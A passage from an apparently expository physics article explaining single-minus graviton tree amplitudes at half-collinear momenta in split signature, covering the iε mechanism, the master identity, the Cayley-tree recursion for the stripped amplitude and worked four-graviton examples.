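If λ₁ and λ₂ are parallel, the sum P = p₁ + p₂ is massless. For four gravitons, P, p₃ and p₄ are then three massless momenta that add up to zero, so either all their λ spinors are parallel or all their λ̃ spinors are. The first case is the half-collinear regime, and the second requires [34] = 0. So for four gravitons with nonzero square brackets, if one angle bracket vanishes, they all do.

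With five or more gravitons, ⟨12⟩ can vanish on its own. Miller explains what happens to a tree amplitude as it approaches zero. The diagrams in which gravitons 1 and 2 meet at a vertex dominate, and the amplitude becomes

(a factor proportional to [12]/⟨12⟩) × (an amplitude with n − 1 gravitons)

where a single graviton of momentum P replaces gravitons 1 and 2. If both were positive, the new graviton is positive. If one was the negative-helicity graviton, the new one is negative. In either case the smaller amplitude is again single-minus, and the same argument applies to it. It vanishes unless its own momenta are half-collinear, which would make all n of the original momenta half-collinear.

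Guevara and colleagues mention an induction based on this idea in their gluon paper. Their graviton calculation leads to the same conclusion in its last step, when graviton n goes on-shell and the result contains delta functions that set all the λ spinors parallel, including λₙ.

Earlier work hinted at this restriction. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* reports a conjecture that single-minus gluon amplitudes are nonzero only on a lower-dimensional set of momenta. The gluon paper credits Witten with noting that these amplitudes are concentrated at a point in twistor space, an alternative to spacetime in which λ supplies half of each particle's coordinates. Brandhuber and colleagues explain that a gluon tree amplitude with q negative helicities is nonzero only when the particles lie on a curve of degree q − 1 in twistor space. For q = 1 the degree is zero, so the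 curve is a point. Particles at the same point have the same λ up to scale, which is the half-collinear condition.

### The frame and momentum conservation

The calculations are simplest in the form given earlier, λᵢ = (1, zᵢ) and λ̃ᵢ = ωᵢ(1, z̃ᵢ), where the matrix of each momentum has rows ωᵢ(1, z̃ᵢ) and ωᵢ(zᵢ, zᵢz̃ᵢ). In ordinary spacetime, z̃ᵢ would be the complex conjugate of zᵢ, and the pair would specify one direction in the sky. The half-collinear condition sets all the zᵢ equal to a common value z and leaves every ωᵢ and z̃ᵢ free. The square brackets are still [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ).

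Momentum conservation normally consists of four equations, but here the bottom row of the total momentum is just z times the top row. Only two equations remain, Σλ̃ᵢ = 0, or

ω₁ + … + ωₙ = 0,  ω₁z̃₁ + … + ωₙz̃ₙ = 0

If the λᵢ are not in this form, the same condition is Σ⟨ri⟩λ̃ᵢ = 0, for any r not parallel to λ. Solving for graviton n gives

ωₙ = −(ω₁ + … + ωₙ₋₁),  z̃ₙ = (ω₁z̃₁ + … + ωₙ₋₁z̃ₙ₋₁) / (ω₁ + … + ωₙ₋₁)

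provided that ωₙ is not zero. If the other ωᵢ are all positive, they act like weights placed at the positions z̃ᵢ, and z̃ₙ is their balance point.

Counting the free numbers shows how special these momenta are. In general, n gravitons have 3n values of z, z̃ and ω, and momentum conservation removes four. Half-collinear gravitons have one common z and 2n values of z̃ and ω, less two for momentum conservation, which makes 2n − 1. The difference is

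(3n − 4) − (2n − 1) = n − 3

For three gravitons, the half-collinear configuration is one of the two that momentum conservation allows, so it needs no extra condition. It needs one extra condition for four gravitons, two for five, and so on.

### A null circle on the celestial torus

Massless particles travel outwards to null infinity, the part of spacetime's boundary that light rays reach. In ordinary spacetime, a particle's direction is a point on the celestial sphere. Atanasov and colleagues show that this sphere becomes a torus in Klein space. The torus has one timelike and one spacelike circle, with angles ψ and φ, and light rays on it follow lines of constant ψ + φ or constant ψ − φ. The first copy of SL(2,ℝ) acts only on ψ + φ and the second only on ψ − φ. In the coordinates of *Celestial OPE in Self Dual Gravity* (2023), one copy acts only on z and the other only on z̃.

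So z corresponds to one of these light-ray angles and z̃ to the other. Half-collinear gravitons share the same z, so they reach the boundary on a single null line, which closes into a circle, at positions given by their values of z̃. On the celestial sphere, by contrast, particles with the same z all go to the same point.

Specifying a point on the torus requires the sign of ω as well as z and z̃. According to *Celestial Leaf Amplitudes* (2023), coordinates like z and z̃ cover only half the torus, because they do not distinguish a point from the one with both ψ and φ shifted by π. In *Celestial Amplitudes as AdS-Witten Diagrams* (2022), the label for ingoing or outgoing particles likewise specifies which half of the torus a momentum points to. If λ̃ is pictured as an arrow in a plane, one full turn of the arrow takes the particle's position once around the null circle, with ω positive on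 one half and negative on the other.

"Ingoing" and "outgoing" therefore depend on the frame, because the second copy of SL(2,ℝ) can move a graviton from one half of the circle to the other. Null infinity is connected in Klein space, whereas in ordinary spacetime it has separate past and future parts that no change of frame exchanges. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that an S-matrix, which relates ingoing states to outgoing ones, cannot be defined directly in Klein space. An "S-vector" replaces it, listing the amplitudes for sets of particles that all come from the same boundary and scatter into nothing.

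### Other limits with small brackets

The half-collinear regime is easy to confuse with several standard limits.

| | In the z, z̃, ω frame | Angle brackets | Square brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-collinear regime | All zᵢ equal | All zero | Generally nonzero |
| Soft limit of graviton s | ωₛ → 0 | Generally nonzero | [sj] → 0 for every j |
| Ordinary collinear limit of 1 and 2 | z₁ → z₂ and z̃₁ → z̃₂ | ⟨12⟩ → 0 | [12] → 0 |
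| One-pair limit | z₁ → z₂ | ⟨12⟩ → 0 | Generally nonzero |

In the soft limit, the whole momentum of one graviton goes to zero, whatever the gravitons' directions. Half-collinear gravitons can have any energies. Guevara and colleagues take a soft limit within the half-collinear regime to check their gluon formula.

In the ordinary collinear limit, two real momenta become parallel in ordinary spacetime, and both of their brackets shrink at the same rate. The factor [12]/⟨12⟩ in a graviton amplitude then keeps a constant size, and only its phase varies. In the one-pair limit, ⟨12⟩ goes to zero while [12] stays fixed, so this factor becomes infinite. Propagators that do not depend on gravitons 1 and 2 alone generally remain finite in that limit, whereas every propagator is singular in the half-collinear regime.

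Soft and collinear limits also differ from the half-collinear regime in that they describe how a nonzero ratio of brackets behaves as some momenta approach special values. For four or more gravitons, the single-minus ratio is zero at all generic momenta, however close they are to being half-collinear, so its limit is also zero.

### Four gravitons in numbers

A convenient example has

ω = (1, 1, 1, −3),  z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2)

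so that λ̃₁ = (1, 0), λ̃₂ = (1, 1), λ̃₃ = (1, 5) and λ̃₄ = (−3, −6). The first components add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 and the second to 0 + 1 + 5 − 6 = 0, so momentum is conserved for any common value of z. The square brackets are

| [12] | [13] | [14] | [23] | [24] | [34] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | 6 | −4 | 3 | −9 |

For instance, [14] = 1 × (−3) × (0 − 2) = 6. Momentum conservation also requires each graviton's brackets with the other three to sum to zero. For graviton 1 the sum is −1 − 5 + 6 = 0, and for graviton 2 it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0.

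In this frame, graviton 4 is ingoing and the other three are outgoing, and the momenta lie in what Guevara and colleagues call the decay region. Subtracting 0.4 times the second component of each λ̃ from the first has determinant 1, so it is an allowed change of frame and leaves all six square brackets unchanged. It turns ω into (1, 0.6, −1, −0.6), which makes gravitons 3 and 4 both ingoing.

The example can also be approached from generic momenta. Keep the same λ̃ᵢ and set z = (0, 9t, 3t, 4t). These momenta add up to zero for every t, and at t = 0 they are half-collinear. In the earlier four-graviton calculation with reference spinor α = (0, 1), the three diagrams equal T times s₁₂, s₂₃ and s₁₃. Here T = 1/t², and the three values of sᵢⱼ are 9t, −24t and 15t, so the diagrams are

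9/t,  −24/t,  15/t

The diagrams sum to zero for every nonzero t, even though each one grows without limit as t approaches zero. At t = 0, each diagram has a nonzero numerator and a zero denominator, so its value depends on the iε term in the propagator.

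## The amplitude as a distribution

The three diagrams in the four-graviton example cancel at every nonzero t and have no definite value at t = 0. Once the iε term is back in the propagators, their sum is a delta function in t. It is still zero at every nonzero t, but its integral across t = 0 is not. All single-minus amplitudes with four or more gravitons come from this effect, which rests on the formula given earlier for the difference between the two versions of a pole:

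1/(x + iε) − 1/(x − iε) = −iδ(x)

With ε = 0.001, for example, the left-hand side is about −0.002i at x = 1 and −2000i at x = 0.

### Two poles that cancel except at one point

Every propagator in a Feynman diagram has the same +iε, so it is not obvious where the opposite sign would come from. It appears because momentum conservation ties together the squared momenta on different internal lines. In an appendix to their gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues start from a well-known identity with two variables b₁ and b₂ and two fixed real numbers a₁ and a₂:

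[a₁/(b₂ + iε) + a₂/(b₁ + iε)] δ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) = −(i/2)[sg(a₁) + sg(a₂)] δ(b₁)δ(b₂)

Here sg(x) is +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. When the identity is applied to amplitudes, the b's are squared momenta, the a's are products of square brackets, and the delta function on the left expresses a linear relation between the squared momenta.

Away from b₁ = b₂ = 0, one can drop the iε and put the two fractions over a common denominator. The result is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/(b₁b₂), and the delta function sets the numerator to zero.

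To see what happens at the origin, note that the points with a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 form a straight line, b₁ = a₂s and b₂ = −a₁s. On this line the second fraction is a₂/(a₂s + iε) = 1/(s + iε/a₂). Only the sign of ε/a₂ matters in the limit, and the same goes for the first fraction, so the bracket becomes

1/(s + iε sg(a₂)) − 1/(s − iε sg(a₁))

| Signs of a₁ and a₂ | Bracket on the line | Limit |
|---|---|---|
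| Both positive | 1/(s + iε) − 1/(s − iε) | −iδ(s) |
| Both negative | 1/(s − iε) − 1/(s + iε) | +iδ(s) |
| a₁ positive, a₂ negative | 1/(s − iε) − 1/(s − iε) | 0 |
| a₁ negative, a₂ positive | 1/(s + iε) − 1/(s + iε) | 0 |

If the signs of a₁ and a₂ differ, the two poles coincide in the complex s plane and cancel. If the signs agree, the poles lie on opposite sides of the real axis, and the cancellation fails at s = 0, leaving a term proportional to δ(s). The product of δ(s) and δ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) equals δ(b₁)δ(b₂), because the change of variables has a determinant of absolute value 1. This gives the right-hand side of the identity.

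### Any number of variables

Larger amplitudes have more internal lines, so Guevara and colleagues generalise the identity to m variables. They call the result the master identity:

δ(a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ) × Σᵢ aᵢ/∏ⱼ≠ᵢ(bⱼ + iε) = i¹⁻ᵐ [∏Θ(aᵢ) − ∏Θ(−aᵢ)] δ(b₁)…δ(bₘ)

The step function Θ(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the right-hand side vanishes unless all the a's have the same sign. Away from the origin, the left-hand side vanishes as before, because its numerator over a common denominator is a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ.

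The proof borrows a method from time-ordered perturbation theory. It treats each bⱼ as an energy and uses a Fourier transform to replace it with a time tⱼ. The delta function on the left becomes an integral over an auxiliary variable γ. Because of the +iε, each factor 1/(bⱼ + iε) becomes a step function, Θ(γaⱼ − tⱼ), up to a constant. The term labelled i has no pole in bᵢ, and it contains aᵢδ(γaᵢ − tᵢ) instead of a step function. This factor is proportional to the derivative of Θ(γaᵢ − tᵢ) with respect to γ.

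The sum over i is therefore just the product rule for differentiating

Θ(γa₁ − t₁) × … × Θ(γaₘ − tₘ)

and the integral over γ is the value of this product at γ = +∞ minus its value at γ = −∞. One can picture the step functions as a row of switches. As γ increases, a switch with positive a turns on at some point, and a switch with negative a turns off. All the switches are on at the end only if every a is positive, and all are on at the start only if every a is negative. The answer does not depend on the times tⱼ, and a constant in time corresponds to a delta function at zero energy.

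In terms of signs, the coefficient for three variables is

−¼[sg(a₁) + sg(a₂) + sg(a₃) + sg(a₁a₂a₃)]

Replacing both poles in each fraction with their delta functions gives the first three terms. The last term comes from the other part of each pole, the principal value, which is 1/x with a symmetrical gap around zero. A product of two principal values can therefore contribute at the origin even though the sum vanishes everywhere else. This does not happen with two variables, because each term has only one pole.

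### Four gravitons at t = 0

The four-graviton example needs only the simplest version of this mechanism. Its three diagrams have squared momenta 9t, −24t and 15t on their internal lines and numerators 81, 576 and 225, the squares of 9, −24 and 15. With the iε term they are

81/(9t + iε),  576/(−24t + iε),  225/(15t + iε)

Writing X for 9, −24 or 15, each one has the limit

X²/(Xt + iε) → X/t − (i/2)|X| δ(t)

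where 1/t stands for the principal value. The absolute value appears because δ(Xt) = δ(t)/|X|. The principal values add up to (9 − 24 + 15)/t = 0, which is the old cancellation. The delta functions add up to

−(i/2)(9 + 24 + 15) δ(t) = −24iδ(t)

They cannot cancel each other, since the numerators of all three diagrams are squares and so have the same sign.

This delta function imposes only one condition, but with four particles, if one angle bracket vanishes, the others must too. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) uses this fact for four gluons to turn the single delta function from a propagator into all three collinear delta functions. The paper derives the gluon amplitude independently, starting from correlators on the boundary of anti-de Sitter space, a negatively curved spacetime. There too, the relevant term cancels for generic momenta, and it becomes the half-collinear amplitude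 once the iε is restored.

For n gravitons, a tree diagram with only cubic vertices has n − 3 internal lines. Half-collinear momenta must satisfy the same number of conditions beyond momentum conservation, so one delta function per internal line is just enough to impose them. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) works in lightcone gauge and replaces the internal propagator with a delta function. This reproduces the four-graviton result of Guevara and colleagues, apart from an overall factor of ½ that the calculation does not track.

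With five particles, the same replacement gives only part of the amplitude. For one of the five diagrams for five gluons in a fixed colour order, *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* replaces both propagators and finds a product of three signs. The five-gluon formula of Guevara and colleagues has eight such products. Five match the five diagrams with both propagators replaced, and the other three come from products of principal values, like the last term in the three-variable identity.

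These results depend on the choice of iε prescription, and Klein space has no separate past and future to pick out the usual one. Guevara and colleagues use the Feynman propagator throughout and mention that other prescriptions exist for Klein space. Reversing the sign of ε would change −24iδ(t) into +24iδ(t), and using only principal values would make the four-graviton amplitude zero.

### The form of the full amplitude

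For any number of gravitons, with graviton n negative, Guevara and colleagues write the amplitude as

𝓜ₙ = i²⁻ⁿ × ⟨rn⟩ⁿ⁺³/(⟨r1⟩³⟨r2⟩³…⟨r n−1⟩³) × M × δ(⟨1n⟩)…δ(⟨n−1 n⟩) × δ²(⟨r1⟩λ̃₁ + … + ⟨rn⟩λ̃ₙ)

where r is a reference spinor that is not parallel to λₙ.

| Factor | What it does |
|---|---|
| i²⁻ⁿ | Collects the factors of −i that accompany the delta functions, so that M is real |
| Ratio of ⟨ri⟩ brackets | Supplies powers of the λ spinors that the helicities require |
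| n − 1 collinear delta functions | Make every λ parallel to λₙ |
| Two momentum delta functions | Impose the two momentum-conservation equations that remain |
| M, the stripped amplitude | Contains the rest of the dependence on the λ̃ spinors |

There are n + 1 delta functions, four from momentum conservation and n − 3 from the propagators.

The powers in the ratio can be checked by rescaling the spinors. For a positive-helicity graviton k, multiplying λₖ by c and dividing λ̃ₖ by c multiplies the ratio by c⁻³ and δ(⟨kn⟩) by c⁻¹, giving the required c⁻⁴. The same rescaling for graviton n multiplies the ratio by cⁿ⁺³ and the n − 1 collinear delta functions together by c¹⁻ⁿ, giving c⁴. The momentum delta functions do not change in either case.

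A real delta function scales with the absolute value of c, so a negative c leaves an extra sign that this count omits. Brandhuber and colleagues point out that M has to absorb this sign, so it is not entirely independent of the rescaling. They move the sign into the collinear factor to get a version of M that is entirely independent.

The amplitude does not depend on r. Any change of r amounts to multiplying it by a number and adding a multiple of λₙ, and the added part drops out of every ⟨ri⟩ when all the λ's are parallel. The powers of r cancel if M scales as r to the power 2(n − 2), the value that Brandhuber and colleagues give. (A footnote in the graviton paper has n − 1, which agrees only for n = 3.)

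In the frame λᵢ = (1, zᵢ) with r = (0, 1), every ⟨ri⟩ equals 1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

𝓜ₙ = i²⁻ⁿ M δ(z₁ − zₙ)…δ(zₙ₋₁ − zₙ) δ²(λ̃₁ + … + λ̃ₙ)

The four-graviton example fits this form with M = 24. The diagrams sum to −24iδ(t), and multiplying by the normalization factor of −i gives −24δ(t), which matches because i²⁻⁴ = −1.

Three gravitons need no iε term at all. In this frame their diagram is proportional to [12]², and momentum conservation requires (z₁ − z₃)λ̃₁ + (z₂ − z₃)λ̃₂ = 0. The two delta functions for this equation equal

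δ(z₁ − z₃)δ(z₂ − z₃)/|[12]|

so M = [12]²/|[12]| = |[12]|. The familiar three-graviton amplitude thus already contains collinear delta functions, but people usually leave them inside the factor for momentum conservation, where they are easy to miss.

Finding M for larger n is the hard part and requires a recursion. The other factors are the same for all half-collinear momenta. To get an ordinary number from 𝓜ₙ, one integrates it over a smooth range of momenta for each graviton, as for a set of wave packets. Only the half-collinear momenta in that range contribute.

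### Rational and distributional parts

Brandhuber and colleagues divide a tree amplitude into two parts. The rational part is the ordinary ratio of brackets found at generic momenta, and the distributional part consists of the terms with extra delta functions. Both follow from the usual Feynman rules with the iε term included. In split signature, the signature of Klein space, every tree amplitude, not only the single-minus ones, acquires distributional terms when the momenta are half-collinear.

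MHV amplitudes are an example. The standard formula for gravitons contains ratios of the form [ij]/⟨ij⟩, and Guevara and colleagues restore the iε by replacing each of them with

[ij]²/((pᵢ + pⱼ)² + iε)

This expression separates into the usual ratio [ij]/⟨ij⟩ and an extra term −(i/2)|[ij]|δ(⟨ij⟩). The extra term matters only when ⟨ij⟩ = 0.

Unlike MHV amplitudes, single-minus amplitudes with four or more gravitons have no rational part. Their distributional part is no more exotic than that of an MHV amplitude, but there is no rational part to obscure it. The old proofs correctly showed that the rational part is zero, but it was a mistake to treat that part as the whole amplitude.

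Brandhuber and colleagues conclude that a claim about the symmetries of scattering amplitudes is incomplete until someone has checked the distributional part as well as the rational part. An argument that works at generic momenta may fail at the special momenta where the delta functions are supported.

### Why the BCFW recursion misses these terms

A standard way to calculate tree amplitudes is the recursion that Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten introduced in 2005, known as BCFW. It shifts the momenta of two particles i and j by a complex number w:

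λᵢ → λᵢ + wλⱼ,  λ̃ⱼ → λ̃ⱼ − wλ̃ᵢ

Both momenta remain massless and their sum stays the same, so momentum is still conserved. The amplitude is now a function of w. For generic momenta, it has a simple pole at each value of w where the shifted momentum on some internal line becomes massless. The coefficient of the pole is a product of two smaller amplitudes, one for each side of that line. If the amplitude falls off fast enough at large w, Cauchy's theorem gives its value at w = 0 as a sum over these poles.

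According to Brandhuber and colleagues, this method cannot produce the distributional terms. It treats the amplitude as a meromorphic function and discards the iε from the start. The derivation also fails for half-collinear momenta. If λᵢ and λⱼ are parallel, λᵢ + wλⱼ is parallel to them too, so the shifted momenta are still half-collinear. The squared momentum on every internal line is then zero for all w, so there are no isolated poles for the recursion to sum over.

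At generic momenta, the BCFW recursion works and gives zero. For four gravitons, a pole would require two single-minus three-graviton amplitudes joined by an internal line. Each requires its three λ's to be parallel, so all four external λ's would have to be parallel, which they are not at generic momenta. The recursion uses the three-graviton single-minus amplitude as a building block, but it cannot connect that amplitude to the single-minus amplitudes with more gravitons.

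This limitation extends to results that rely on BCFW. The usual proof that tree amplitudes in the most supersymmetric gauge theory have a hidden "dual superconformal" symmetry uses BCFW, so Brandhuber and colleagues had to find a separate proof for the single-minus case. The Berends–Giele recursion, which Guevara and colleagues use in both papers, avoids the problem because it keeps every propagator explicit, with its iε.

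### Complex momenta

It is less clear whether the amplitudes also exist for complex half-collinear momenta. Guevara and colleagues list complexified momenta among the cases where single-minus amplitudes are nonzero in the abstracts of both their papers, but in a footnote to the gluon paper they say only that they believe this and that it would be interesting to understand the continuation. Their explicit formulas are for real spinors.

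When Brandhuber and colleagues say the amplitude is zero for complex momenta, they are treating it as a meromorphic function of the spinors. A meromorphic function that vanishes throughout an open region vanishes everywhere, so it cannot be zero at all generic momenta and nonzero on a special subset. The delta functions arise only when one restricts the momenta to real values and uses the iε to specify the side from which to approach each pole.

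The two positions are compatible because one concerns a function and the other a distribution. It remains unsettled whether there is a natural distribution for complex momenta that matches the one in Klein space. The formulas for real momenta do not carry over directly because they contain signs and absolute values, and |x| is not analytic. Continuing it from positive x gives x, while continuing it from negative x gives −x.

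One candidate uses holomorphic delta functions, which Brandhuber and colleagues discuss for gluons. The function 1/w does not depend on the complex conjugate w̄ except at w = 0, where its derivative with respect to w̄ is a delta function. This derivative too vanishes at every generic point and has a nonzero integral. Multiplying the argument of a holomorphic delta function by X divides the function by X, whereas a real delta function would be divided by |X|. Without the absolute values, no sign functions vary with the momenta, so the stripped gluon amplitude has the same value, −1, 0 or 1, for all half-collinear momenta.

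Swapping one kind of delta function for the other replaces each |X| with X. For three gravitons, [12]²/|[12]| becomes [12]²/[12] = [12], which is still nonzero. For four gravitons, 9 + 24 + 15 becomes 9 − 24 + 15 = 0. The swap alone therefore doesn't give a nonzero four-graviton amplitude, and some further rule for choosing the contours would be necessary. Brandhuber and colleagues list the complex counterpart of the stripped gluon amplitude for any number of particles as an open question.

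Later papers have not settled the matter. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* describes the amplitudes as nonzero for complex momenta or in split signature, but cites Guevara and colleagues for this. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* sets up its four-gluon calculation with complex momenta, but then applies the iε rule and arrives at the same sign functions as the Klein-space formula. It obtains real half-collinear momenta by restricting to Klein space.

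## The general formula for any number of gravitons

To find the stripped amplitude M, Guevara and colleagues return to the current J from the earlier proof, in which graviton n is off-shell and the others have positive helicity. With iε in every propagator, J also contains delta functions at half-collinear momenta, and some of these remain when graviton n goes on-shell. They track these delta functions by replacing the Feynman diagrams with Cayley trees, graphs whose vertices are the gravitons.

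### The recursion for the off-shell current

Let S be a set of positive-helicity gravitons with total momentum P_S, and let λ̃_S be the sum of their λ̃ spinors. For two sets A and B, [A,B] is the square bracket of λ̃_A and λ̃_B, which equals the sum of [ij] over all i in A and j in B. For example, [1,23] = [12] + [13].

In the frame λᵢ = (1, zᵢ), with reference spinor (0, 1), the factors for the external gravitons all equal 1. The Berends–Giele recursion is then

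J(i) = 1,  J(S) = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² J(A) J(B)

where the sum runs over all ways to split S into two nonempty sets. It comes from the cubic vertex next to the off-shell leg, where two other lines meet, each leading to a smaller current. The factor [A,B]² belongs to the vertex and 1/(P_S² + iε) to the off-shell leg.

For gluons in a fixed colour order, A and B must be consecutive groups. Gravitons have no colour order, so every split into A and B is included. Three gravitons can be split in three ways, one for each diagram in the earlier four-graviton example.

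### From Feynman diagrams to Cayley trees

At generic momenta the recursion has a simple solution, which Miller gives for any number of gravitons. Draw a tree whose vertices are the gravitons in S, give each edge between i and j the weight [ij]/⟨ij⟩, and multiply the weights. The current is the sum T(S) of these products over all such trees. With tᵢⱼ for [ij]/⟨ij⟩, three gravitons give

T(1,2,3) = t₁₂t₂₃ + t₁₃t₂₃ + t₁₂t₁₃

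A vertex of a Cayley tree can have any number of edges. For four positive-helicity gravitons and an off-shell leg, there are 15 cubic Feynman diagrams but 16 Cayley trees.

To show that T(S) solves the recursion, Guevara and colleagues use an identity for the squared momentum. Removing an edge e between u and v splits a tree into two parts, A_e containing u and B_e containing v. For every Cayley tree on S,

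P_S² = Σ ⟨uv⟩[A_e,B_e]

where the sum runs over the edges of the tree. To prove it, expand each [A_e,B_e] into brackets [ij] of individual gravitons. A given [ij] appears once for every edge on the path from i to j. Along this path the factors ⟨uv⟩ = z_u − z_v add up to zᵢ − zⱼ = ⟨ij⟩, because the intermediate values cancel. The total is the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs, which is P_S².

In the earlier example with z = (0, 9t, 3t, 4t), the tree 1–2–3 gives

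⟨12⟩[1,23] + ⟨23⟩[12,3] = (−9t)(−6) + (6t)(−9) = 0

as it should, since the total momentum of gravitons 1, 2 and 3 is −p₄.

Now multiply the weight of a tree by P_S² and use the identity. In the term for edge e, the factor ⟨uv⟩ cancels the denominator of that edge's weight and leaves [uv][A_e,B_e] times the weights of two smaller trees, one on A_e and one on B_e. Many trees on S break into the same two smaller trees, one for each choice of u in A_e and v in B_e. Adding them replaces [uv] by [A_e,B_e], so the sum over all trees is

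P_S² T(S) = Σ [A,B]² T(A) T(B)

Dividing by P_S² gives the recursion.

### The contact term

This cancellation can fail where the denominators vanish. To include half-collinear momenta, Guevara and colleagues give each edge the weight [ij]²/((pᵢ + pⱼ)² + iε), as they do for MHV amplitudes. T(S) then satisfies the recursion only up to a contact term, which is zero unless all the gravitons in S have the same z.

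The master identity supplies this term, one tree at a time. Its b's are the squared momenta ⟨uv⟩[uv] for the edges, and its a's are the ratios

a_e = [A_e,B_e]/[uv]

The identity for the squared momentum then becomes P_S² = Σ a_e b_e. While graviton n is off-shell, P_S² is another variable, with coefficient −1. Delta functions appear only when all the coefficients have the same sign, so a tree contributes only if all its ratios are negative. Such a tree contributes the product of |[uv]| over its edges.

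The sum over trees defines the vertex

V(S) = Σ_trees ∏_edges |[uv]| Θ(−a_e)

where Θ is the step function. The corrected identity is

T(S) − δ_S V(S) = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² T(A) T(B)

with δ_S standing for the delta functions that set all z in S equal, times i to the power 1 − |S|, where |S| is the number of gravitons in S. For two gravitons the only ratio is [12]/[12] = 1, so V(1,2) = 0 and there is no contact term.

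### Blocks of collinear gravitons

The full current has to include cases where some gravitons share the same z and others do not. Guevara and colleagues therefore divide S into blocks S₁, …, S_A. Within each block, delta functions make the λ spinors parallel, so the block's total momentum is massless. The block then enters the Cayley trees like a single graviton, with the sum of its λ̃ spinors as its own λ̃. The current is

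J(S) = Σ T(S₁,…,S_A) × ∏ M̄(S_a) δ_{S_a}

where the sum runs over all ways to divide S into any number of blocks. The numbers M̄(S_a), called preamplitudes, are the weights of the blocks.

The recursion determines these weights. Put the formula for J into its right-hand side and collect the terms that have the same blocks. The blocks can be split between the two smaller currents in every possible way, and the corrected identity turns this sum into T minus a contact term. The T part reproduces the terms in J with two or more blocks. What remains is a set of contact terms in which all the gravitons of S are collinear, and these have to equal the term in J with a single block. Hence

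M̄(i) = 1,  M̄(i,j) = 0,  M̄(S) = −Σ V(S₁,…,S_A) M̄(S₁)…M̄(S_A)

The last formula applies to three or more gravitons and sums over all divisions of S into at least three blocks. Divisions into two blocks would add nothing because V vanishes for two arguments. The first nontrivial case is M̄(1,2,3) = −V(1,2,3).

Guevara and colleagues use the same construction in their gluon paper, but with ordered blocks and with chains instead of trees. Each edge contributes only the sign of [uv] for gluons, whereas it contributes |[uv]| for gravitons. The graviton amplitude therefore depends on the sizes of the brackets as well as their signs.

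### Putting the last graviton on-shell

As in the earlier proof, the amplitude is the limit of −ip²J as p² goes to zero, where p is the momentum of graviton n. The one-block term vanishes because it has no pole to cancel p². For a tree with two or more vertices, we replace p² by Σ a_e b_e. Each term of this sum cancels the pole of one edge and leaves the others.

This is exactly the expression in the master identity, and momentum conservation supplies the required delta function, δ(Σ a_e b_e). The off-shell leg no longer adds a coefficient of −1, so trees whose ratios are all positive now contribute too, with the opposite sign to those whose ratios are all negative. Their sum is a second vertex,

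V̄(S) = Σ_trees ∏_edges |[uv]| Θ(+a_e)

Guevara and colleagues call V the retarded vertex and V̄ the advanced one. After removing the universal factors, they obtain the stripped amplitude

M = Σ [V̄(S₁,…,S_A) − V(S₁,…,S_A)] × M̄(S₁)…M̄(S_A)

where the sum runs over all divisions of the n − 1 positive-helicity gravitons into at least two blocks. Together with the formula for the preamplitudes, this determines every single-minus graviton tree amplitude at half-collinear momenta. It is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams, and all that remains is arithmetic with square brackets.

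### Three and four gravitons

With three gravitons, the two positive-helicity ones form the only Cayley tree, with a single edge whose ratio is 1. So V = 0, V̄ = |[12]| and

M₁₂₃ = |[12]|

as found earlier from the three-graviton diagram.

With four gravitons, every division that contains a block of two contributes zero because M̄(i,j) = 0. The only division left has three blocks of one graviton each, so M₁₂₃₄ = V̄(1,2,3) − V(1,2,3). The table shows the trees for the earlier example with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2), where [12] = −1, [13] = −5 and [23] = −4.

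| Cayley tree | Ratios for its two edges | Product of edge factors | In V̄ | In V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3 | [1,23]/[12] = 6 and [12,3]/[23] = 9/4 | 1 × 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1–3–2 | [1,23]/[13] = 6/5 and [2,13]/[23] = 3/4 | 5 × 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 2–1–3 | [13,2]/[12] = −3 and [12,3]/[13] = 9/5 | 1 × 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both ratios are positive for the first two trees, so their step functions are 1 in V̄ and 0 in V. The third tree has one positive and one negative ratio, so one of its step functions is 0 in each vertex. Therefore V = 0 and V̄ = 4 + 20 + 0 = 24, which gives M = 24.

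Guevara and colleagues also rearrange the step functions into a closed form,

M₁₂₃₄ = ½(|[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]|)

For the example, this is ½(9 + 15 + 24) = 24, with one term from each Feynman diagram. The diagrams contribute 4.5, 7.5 and 12, while the Cayley trees contribute 4, 20 and 0, so only the totals agree.

The closed form can be shortened further because square brackets satisfy the Schouten identity, [12][34] − [13][24] + [14][23] = 0. When three real numbers add up to zero, the largest absolute value is the sum of the other two, so it is half the sum of all three. M₁₂₃₄ is therefore the largest of |[12][34]|, |[13][24]| and |[14][23]|.

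### Five gravitons and the growth in terms

Five gravitons are the first case with a nontrivial block. One block can contain three gravitons and another the fourth, which gives

M₁₂₃₄₅ = V̄(1,2,3,4) − V(1,2,3,4) − |[15]|V(2,3,4) − |[25]|V(1,3,4) − |[35]|V(1,2,4) − |[45]|V(1,2,3)

There are 16 Cayley trees on four vertices, so the first two vertices have 32 terms between them. The other four vertices have three terms each, for a total of 44. Many of these terms vanish at any particular momenta, and which ones do depends on the signs of the ratios.

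Repeatedly substituting the formula for the preamplitudes removes the recursion and gives a sum over rooted trees whose n − 1 leaves are the positive-helicity gravitons. The root has at least two branches and contributes V̄ − V. Every other branching point has at least three branches and contributes −V. The arguments of each vertex are the total λ̃ spinors of its branches. There are five such trees for five gravitons, one for each way of grouping the gravitons in the formula above, and 16 for six gravitons. Expanding every vertex into Cayley trees produces many more terms.

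| Gravitons | Cayley trees on the n − 1 positive-helicity gravitons | Terms in M |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 44 |
| 6 | 125 | 510 |
| 7 | 1,296 | 7,332 |

Cayley's formula gives (n − 1)ⁿ⁻³ trees on n − 1 vertices, or 4,782,969 trees for ten gravitons. This number grows slightly faster than exponentially, though Guevara and colleagues describe the growth as exponential.

### Chambers and walls

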